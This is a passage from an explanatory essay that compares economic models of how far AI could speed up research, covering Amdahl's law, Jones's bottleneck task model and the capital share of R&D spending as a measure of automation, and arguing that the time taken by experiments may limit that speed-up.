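Davidson's other main argument is that researchers could learn more from experiments on the same chips. More efficient algorithms let them run more trials, provided that the trial models don't also have to become more capable. Researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing runs early and learn more from small ones. A sceptic can reply that only trials near the frontier matter. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world's capacity for such trials fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Companies hired many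 more researchers over the same period, and their work may have made up for the missing trials. If so, that is some evidence that labor can replace frontier-scale experiments. Epoch AI has noted that capacity for frontier trials may since have begun to rise, because the growth of training runs slowed while companies kept building data centres.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion until AI labor had grown about 100,000-fold beyond the human contribution. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that better algorithms and other software improvements alone will, within a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

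A comment on Davidson's post raises a more basic problem for the formula. In the 13 years since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition system, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight powers of ten, while human labor on frontier AI research had grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes for each other, one of them should have become a hard limit, yet companies still pay heavily for both.

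Suppose that ρ is −0.4, that compute and researchers each took half of spending in 2012, and that the ratio of compute to labor has since grown 10,000-fold. Under the formula, compute's share should have fallen to about 2%, but in the accounts above it is well over half. For compute's share to be 60% today, it would have had to be about 98% in 2012, which would mean that extra researchers were almost worthless then.

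This objection is much weaker if the true input is the number of frontier-scale experiments, which has not grown by anything like eight powers of ten. Companies would have to spend ever more on compute just to keep that number constant. So a weakest-link model, such as Benjamin Jones's more general one, could still fit AI research if small trials are a poor guide to large models.

### Capital's share as a sign of automation

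Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and what follows from it. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Capital's share of R&D spending here counts only compute as capital, a narrower definition than most R&D accounts use. Total spending includes labor, compute and other costs. Companies already keep the necessary records, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figure confidentially, perhaps publishing only an industry total.

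They expect the share to rise as AI systems replace paid staff. It could also rise because companies do larger training runs, pay more for chips or waste more computing time. In the invented example below, two very different changes produce the same increase.

| $ million | Before | AI agents replace half the staff | Larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| AI agents that do research | 100 | 300 | 100 |
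| Experiments and training runs | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Capital share | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Agents' share of compute | 17% | 38% | 6% |

When agents replace staff, the capital share rises by 20 points while experiments and training runs stay at 50% of spending. The extra compute runs agents that do the thinking people used to do. A rising capital share is therefore not evidence that AI research has become more experimental.

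Two of Chan and colleagues' other measures would help tell the cases apart. One is the number of researchers, which falls only in the first case. The other is how compute is divided among training, experiments, evaluation, AI agents inside the company and outside customers. Companies consider this breakdown commercially sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs. Chan and colleagues also propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time between tasks such as designing experiments, monitoring runs and checking AI-written code. This would give AI research time-use data, which laboratory sciences mostly lack.

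A flat capital share would not rule out automation either. Agents may need little compute compared with the experiments they run. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a takeoff scenario, the leading company in 2027 uses only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Human researchers can also become more valuable while some tasks still need them, so companies may keep hiring and raise pay. Chan and colleagues warn that a single task of this kind, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress after AI has taken over nearly everything else. Automating that last task might then speed up research dramatically while barely changing the capital share.

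## How models of AI-driven progress turn a share into a speed limit

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *s* of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes *k* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

The speed-up stays below 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. A ten-hour job with four hours at the bench can never take less than four hours, so it can become at most 2.5 times as fast.

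If AI speeds up everything except experiment, then experiment's share of research sets a limit on how far research can accelerate. In the invented laboratory, that share ran from 18% to 63%, depending on the measure:

| Measure of experiment | Share | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, equipment and supplies only | 18% | 1.7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Money, with bench wages added | 42% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
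| Hours of the whole team | 45% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Elapsed time | 63% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Only the last row concerns how soon a result arrives, while the others concern how many results the laboratory gets for its money or its staff's hours. The robot that cut bench work to 14% of the team's hours would raise the limit for hours from 2.2 to about 7, but might barely change the limit for elapsed time.

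When the share is measured by elapsed time, thinking ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The maximum is 1.6, so even much better AI would add little.

The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up everything outside the experiments. In the eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, experiments took 27% of the elapsed time, which gives a maximum speedup of 3.7 times. But the other 73% included waits for ethics committees and journals, which faster thinking by the researchers would not shorten.

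Using Amdahl's law means assuming that each result needs as much experiment as before and that nobody moves money between parts of the work. Economists have built models that relax these assumptions, and these can give very different speed limits.

### Jones's model of research tasks

The most explicit of these models comes from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks. For *n* equally important tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, the rate of progress is proportional to

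((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / *n*)^(1/θ)

This is a general formula for averages, and the bottleneck parameter θ determines the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes θ is below zero, which gives the weakest tasks more influence. At θ = −1 the formula becomes the harmonic average, which also underlies Amdahl's law. If two tasks start with an output of 1 and one rises to infinity, their harmonic average rises only to 2.

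In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. It divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

Jones estimated how much machines already contribute from R&D accounts, where about a third of spending goes on things other than pay. If laboratories divide their budgets in the best way, this share also gives the effect of a small improvement, so machines that are 1% more productive speed up progress by about 0.33%.

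Making the machines more productive brings diminishing returns. At θ = −1, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 when all the machines become ten times as productive, 2.0 when they become a hundred times as productive, and 2.25 when they become infinitely productive.

### Why moving money squares the limit

Amdahl's law would give 1.5 for that last case, because people's tasks account for the remaining two-thirds of spending. Jones's answer is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. The difference comes from how the laboratory uses the money it saves.

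Suppose that research has only two parts, experiment and thinking, and that θ = −1. The laboratory spends E on experiment and T on thinking, out of a budget of 1. Progress is then

1 / (*a*/E + *b*/T)

where *a* and *b* describe how costly each part is. The best split gives experiment the share *s* = √*a* / (√*a* + √*b*), and progress is 1/(√*a* + √*b*)².

When thinking becomes free, *b* falls to zero. If the laboratory keeps spending the same amount on experiment, progress rises to *s*/*a*, which is 1/*s* times the old rate, as under Amdahl's law. But the laboratory no longer has to pay for thinking, so it can spend its whole budget on experiment. Doing so raises E from *s* to 1, which multiplies progress by 1/*s* again, for a total speed-up of 1/*s*².

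The invented laboratory spends $420,000 of its $1 million budget on experiments, including bench wages. If thinking were free, the laboratory would be 2.4 times as productive. Moving the other $580,000 to experiments would pay for 2.4 times as many, so the limit would be about 5.7.

Jones's main results follow from the same rule. Add up the share of spending on tasks that do not improve, divide 1 by it, and square the answer:

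- If machines become perfect at all current non-labor tasks, people's tasks remain, with two-thirds of spending. The limit is 1.5² = 2.25.
- If they become perfect at only half of those tasks, five-sixths of spending remains, and the limit is 1.2² = 1.44.
- If they become perfect at all the non-labor tasks and also take over 25% of people's tasks, half of spending remains. The limit is 2² = 4.
- If they take over 90% of people's tasks instead, one-fifteenth remains, and the limit is 15² = 225.

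The 225 assumes both that AI automates 90% of what researchers do and that every telescope, centrifuge, building and chemical becomes infinitely productive. Jones points out that gains of this size are even harder to achieve if AI does only some of the machine tasks. The table below applies the same rule to cases where the existing equipment and materials improve only partly or not at all.

| People's tasks that AI does perfectly | All non-labor tasks perfect | Half of them perfect | None of them improved |
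|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 6.3 |
| All | No limit | 36 | 9 |

The last column is the closest to a world where thinking is abundant and experiments are unchanged. Its bottom row still relies on the optimistic assumption that AI also does the technicians' work perfectly.

Jones defines AI as transformative for a field if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ = −1 and machines that do all non-labor tasks perfectly, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of people's research tasks to reach that speed. If equipment and materials didn't improve, AI would fall just short even after taking over every human task.

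Smaller gains would still matter a great deal. Raising productivity growth by 44%, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would make living standards almost 50 times as high after 150 years, instead of about 15 times at the old rate.

### Waiting time is harder to buy

Squaring the limit makes sense for experiments that a laboratory can run at the same time. If a chemist has to test 1,000 compounds, twice the money can pay for twice as many machines and technicians, and the tests can finish in about half the time.

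It makes much less sense for a single long experiment. In the invented laboratory, extra money would pay for more cultures, but the cells in each one would grow no faster. If every project needs those 15 months of experiments, the limit on elapsed time stays at 1.6 and is not squared.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a broader version of this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell argues that standard growth models leave this out. They allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

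In Trammell's own model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing work among them and combining the results. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate without end, but later. If it improves more slowly still, growth may settle at a higher rate instead.

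Trammell thinks research inputs have usually been the scarcer of the two, so past data are of little use for predicting what happens when researchers become abundant. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the technology for working in parallel improves. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

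Jones's calculation also assumes that laboratories can buy more equipment and hire more people at today's prices. That is reasonable for one laboratory, or even for R&D as a whole, which is only about 3% of the economy. But if every biology laboratory in the world tried to double its animal experiments in the same year, the wages of trained technicians and the price of suitable animals would surely rise, and part of the extra money would cover those increases instead of more experiments.

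### When a high capital share speeds up growth

In Jones's model, spending on equipment other than AI appears to be an obstacle. Besiroglu and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that more capital-intensive research should make the economy grow faster.

They start from the fact that capital can accumulate and the human population cannot grow nearly as fast. In their model, the stock of ideas, A, grows at the rate

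dA/dt = B × K^β × L^γ × A^φ

where K is research capital and L is the number of scientists. The exponents β and γ give the percentage gain in the rate of progress from 1% more capital or 1% more scientists, B sets the scale, and φ describes how earlier ideas affect the search for new ones. If β rises, investment in research capital becomes more productive. More investment brings more ideas, which make the economy larger, and a larger economy invests more. In the long run ideas grow at the rate

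(β + γ) / (1 − β − φ) × population growth

so a higher β raises growth permanently.

The estimates of β and γ for research that uses deep learning come from data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Computing power served as the capital. The measure of each research team's skill came from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. The main regression covers 136 models that classify images or detect objects in them.

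In that regression, 1% more computing was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28–0.30% faster progress. Across all versions of the analysis, the estimates imply that a company should spend 29–44% of its research budget on computing. In the model, if the rest of American R&D became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1–2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021.

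The table shows how strongly growth depends on capital's share in this model. It uses the paper's values of 0.4 for γ and 0.5 for φ, and population growth of 1% a year, which reproduces the paper's results.

| Capital's share of research spending | Long-run productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 1.1% |
| 34% | 2.1% |
| 37% | 2.4% |

The forecast depends on having enough data. Computer vision researchers have plenty of labelled images, but Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that extra computing may achieve less where data are scarce, as with protein structures, which are slow and expensive to measure. They expect people to pay to collect data with better sensors and faster instruments when a problem matters enough economically. They may well be right, but some of the new capital would then have to go into experiments.

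Jones's results differ from those of Besiroglu and colleagues partly because Jones calculates the immediate speed-up from a fixed budget, while Besiroglu and colleagues calculate growth after decades of investment. They also make different assumptions about substitution. Besiroglu and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between computing and scientists at 1, which means that neither input can impose a ceiling on progress. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, which means that either input can impose one.

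Under both models, the main thing to look for in a field is whether researchers can scale up the experimental input. Investors can pay for more chips or DNA sequencers within a few years, so a field that depends on them could gain a lot as the economy grows. They can't buy more years of patient follow-up for the same drug, and a second Large Hadron Collider would take decades to plan and build. The same 40% share for experiment could therefore mean fast growth in one field and a hard limit in another.

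### From a measured share to a limit

Jones's one-third is not experiment's share of spending, which R&D accounts do not give, and squaring makes any error worse.

For drug companies, the rough calculation from the 2022 accounts put experiment at 16%, 43% or 72% of R&D spending, depending on how much of the wages and unclear costs it counted as experiment. At θ = −1, these shares give limits of 39, 5.4 and 1.9. The accounts are compatible with all three, so they alone can't show whether abundant thinking could at most roughly double the output of drug research or multiply it by up to 39.

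Even an accurate share is an average, so it can mislead about the effect of a small change. The rule that a 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by 1% times their share of spending holds only if laboratories have divided their money in the best way, which they often can't do. A university may have a grant for a microscope but none for the technician to run it. Another $50,000 for wages would then help far more than another $50,000 for equipment, even though the accounts would show a large share for equipment.

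Averages also hide differences between projects. Suppose a laboratory does two kinds of project, which take equally long today. Experiments take 10% of the time in one kind and 80% in the other, or 45% on average. If thinking took no time, the laboratory would finish the first kind ten times as fast and the second only 1.25 times as fast. If it kept doing equal numbers of both, it would finish projects 2.2 times as fast overall. But many researchers would then choose more of the first kind, so the number of finished projects could rise much more than 2.2-fold. Science might not advance as much, because the neglected projects might include the most valuable ones.

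The shares also change as AI gets cheaper. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, spending shifts from inputs that have become cheap to those that still slow the work. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compared this with the wider economy, where people spend more on restaurant meals than on computers because computers have become so cheap.

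A forecaster therefore has to know when someone measured the share. Suppose that the price of thinking in the invented laboratory falls to a quarter of what it was, that θ = −1, and that the laboratory divides its money in the best way. Progress doubles, and experiment's share of spending rises from 42% to 59%. The old share gives a limit of 5.7 and the new one gives 2.9. The two limits are consistent, because the laboratory has already gained a factor of 2. But a forecaster who used the new share to calculate the limit on progress relative to the time before AI would get 2.9 instead of 5.7.

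### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limit depends on θ as much as on the share. For other values of θ, the exponent is 1 − 1/θ instead of 2:

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Limit if experiment takes 18% of money | Limit if it takes 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 12 | 3.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 31 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 171 | 13 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

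Jones's preferred value of −1 comes mainly from a study of teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) gave each scientist or inventor an index based on citations and tested how well different averages of the members' indices predicted the impact of their joint work. The less-cited members mattered more, and the best average was typically close to the harmonic one. For two authors with indices of 9 and 1, the ordinary average is 5, but the harmonic average is only 1.8. Jones reports that θ was negative in all the hundreds of fields they analysed, with a median of about −1.

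This is good evidence that strong colleagues cannot fully make up for weak ones. It is much weaker evidence about AI and experiments, because the study looked at people, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply, but two coauthors may do similar work, and their citation records do not show who did the experiments. The differences between coauthors are tiny compared with the infinite improvements in Jones's calculations, so a curve that fits ordinary teams could be badly wrong that far outside the data.

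Besiroglu and colleagues did vary a machine input, and their estimates of the elasticity of substitution clustered around 1, which would mean there is no ceiling. However, their approximation is most accurate near 1. Their data also come from two computer vision tasks, where every experiment is a computation, so their result is weak evidence about wet labs.

Jones also argues from history. Statistical software can run a regression in seconds that would take a person a lifetime by hand. Regressions are central to economics, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved human sight almost without limit, but cosmologists still struggle with dark matter and biologists with many diseases. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. The remaining problems may also have become harder, in which case the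 software could have helped a great deal even if progress only stayed steady.

Particle physics is a closer comparison. According to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), in a comment on the paper, examines how computing transformed key tasks in the field while people kept doing a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new work for people, which keeps the human share high.

This case counts against the idea that a powerful machine soon leaves researchers with little to do. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Computers also let physicists build experiments that produce far more data than people could have sorted by hand, so the human share of the work could have stayed the same while physicists learned much more each year.

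### Better ideas and fewer experiments

The strongest reason to doubt these limits is that better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. A chemist with a better theory may need to test ten compounds instead of a hundred. If AI halved the experiments in each of the invented laboratory's projects, and thinking took no time, the projects would take 7.5 months instead of 24. The limit for elapsed time would double from 1.6 to 3.2.

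Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model science as a search through huge numbers of possible combinations. They divide the search into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. In their model, scientific productivity is the product of the productivity at each stage, so designs that are ten times as good make science ten times as productive. This holds even if testing gets no faster, because each test yields more.

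The formula therefore leaves out the ceiling that Jones finds. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the gains for a long time. They also expect AI to help most where it can learn from large amounts of data, and people to keep an advantage where data are sparse. In new areas of research, scientists may have to run many experiments before AI can identify which ones to skip.

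Better choices about which drugs to test could reduce the cost of trials per approved drug, but they would not bring any single drug to patients sooner. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that human trials cost $965 million per approved drug, including the trials of drugs that failed. If companies could pick only drugs that would succeed, and the cost of each trial stayed the same, that figure would fall to $339 million. The same spending on trials would then produce nearly three times as many approvals, but each successful drug would still spend about 81 months in trials.

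AI can also create more experimental work. In his talk, Jones described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Someone still has to make a predicted material and test whether it is useful. Whether AI adds or removes experimental work overall probably depends on the goal. A team that needs one good battery material may run fewer tests, while a field that wants to explore every promising material may run many more.

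### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, a different economist from Benjamin Jones, has applied similar reasoning to economic growth as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on studies of how companies combine capital and labor and on the income that goes to the owners of computers. Around 2000, that income was about 4.3% of the value American businesses produced. Recently it was 3.0%, even though computing power had grown enormously. If computers cannot easily replace other inputs, their share should fall as computing power grows.

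Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work perfectly and nothing else changed. Taking that work to be a third of the economy, they find that output would rise by just under a fifth. If the elasticity were 0.5, output would be 1.5 times as high, the same as under Amdahl's law. This is lower than Benjamin Jones's 2.25 times because Jones and Tonetti hold the other inputs fixed in this calculation, so nobody moves money to the remaining tasks.

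In the model, automation then spreads over time, in research as well as in production. New ideas improve the machines, the machines take over more tasks, and this produces more ideas. If AI continues past trends, growth rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

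The gap between these futures shows that even a strong bottleneck need not last. In the model, most past growth came from moving more tasks to machines rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. Under the model's main assumptions, 87% of productivity growth in American business after 1950 would have disappeared if automation had stopped that year. This suggests that automating experiments could matter more for research than making AI better at thinking.

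The numbers are sensitive to their assumptions, and Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary. They call their measure of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and of people in American business from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The model also doesn't treat experiments separately. Ideas come from the same mix of tasks as everything else, so the model cannot show what happens if laboratories are harder to automate than factories or offices.

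Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks can occur at two levels. A field may advance slowly because of its own hardest tasks, and the economy may then grow slowly because of its slowest fields. A tenfold acceleration in software would therefore do much less for living standards than the same acceleration across most kinds of research.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of the uncertainty comes from applying one share to a whole field or economy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes starting from a single technology instead. A forecaster would define the technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time or resources they would need to develop it.

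For a drug, such an estimate could list the laboratory tests, the animal studies and each phase of trials, and mark which of them can run at the same time. It would replace a general share for experiment with the time each step takes, which money could shorten in some cases. The forecaster could then change the assumptions about AI and see whether the completion date changes. Thinking is no longer what delays the drug if a hundred times as many AI workers would save only a month.

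Epoch AI knows of only one public engineering study that makes its assumptions about AI explicit. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labor and found that it could double in size within weeks. Older engineering studies offer some encouragement. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and that the record might look worse if all the failed attempts were visible.

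Epoch AI suggests that forecasters start with AI that only matches the best human experts, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superhuman AI would do. If a billion such AI workers could develop a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. Smarter AI might also succeed where these workers would fail, by finding a route they would miss.

Tsiolkovsky's calculation also shows a limit of the method. He could tell from known physics that such a rocket was possible, but not how many engines would explode during its development. Drug developers are usually in a worse position, because they often don't know which experiments they will need until earlier ones have failed.

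Benjamin Jones would instead measure the tasks within a field directly. One template for this is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21%. Researchers could use such tests to compare what AI and people achieve per dollar. They could also estimate θ by varying the effort put into some tasks and measuring how the final result changes. The same tests in biology would be much more expensive, because each trial would need months of experiments in a working laboratory.
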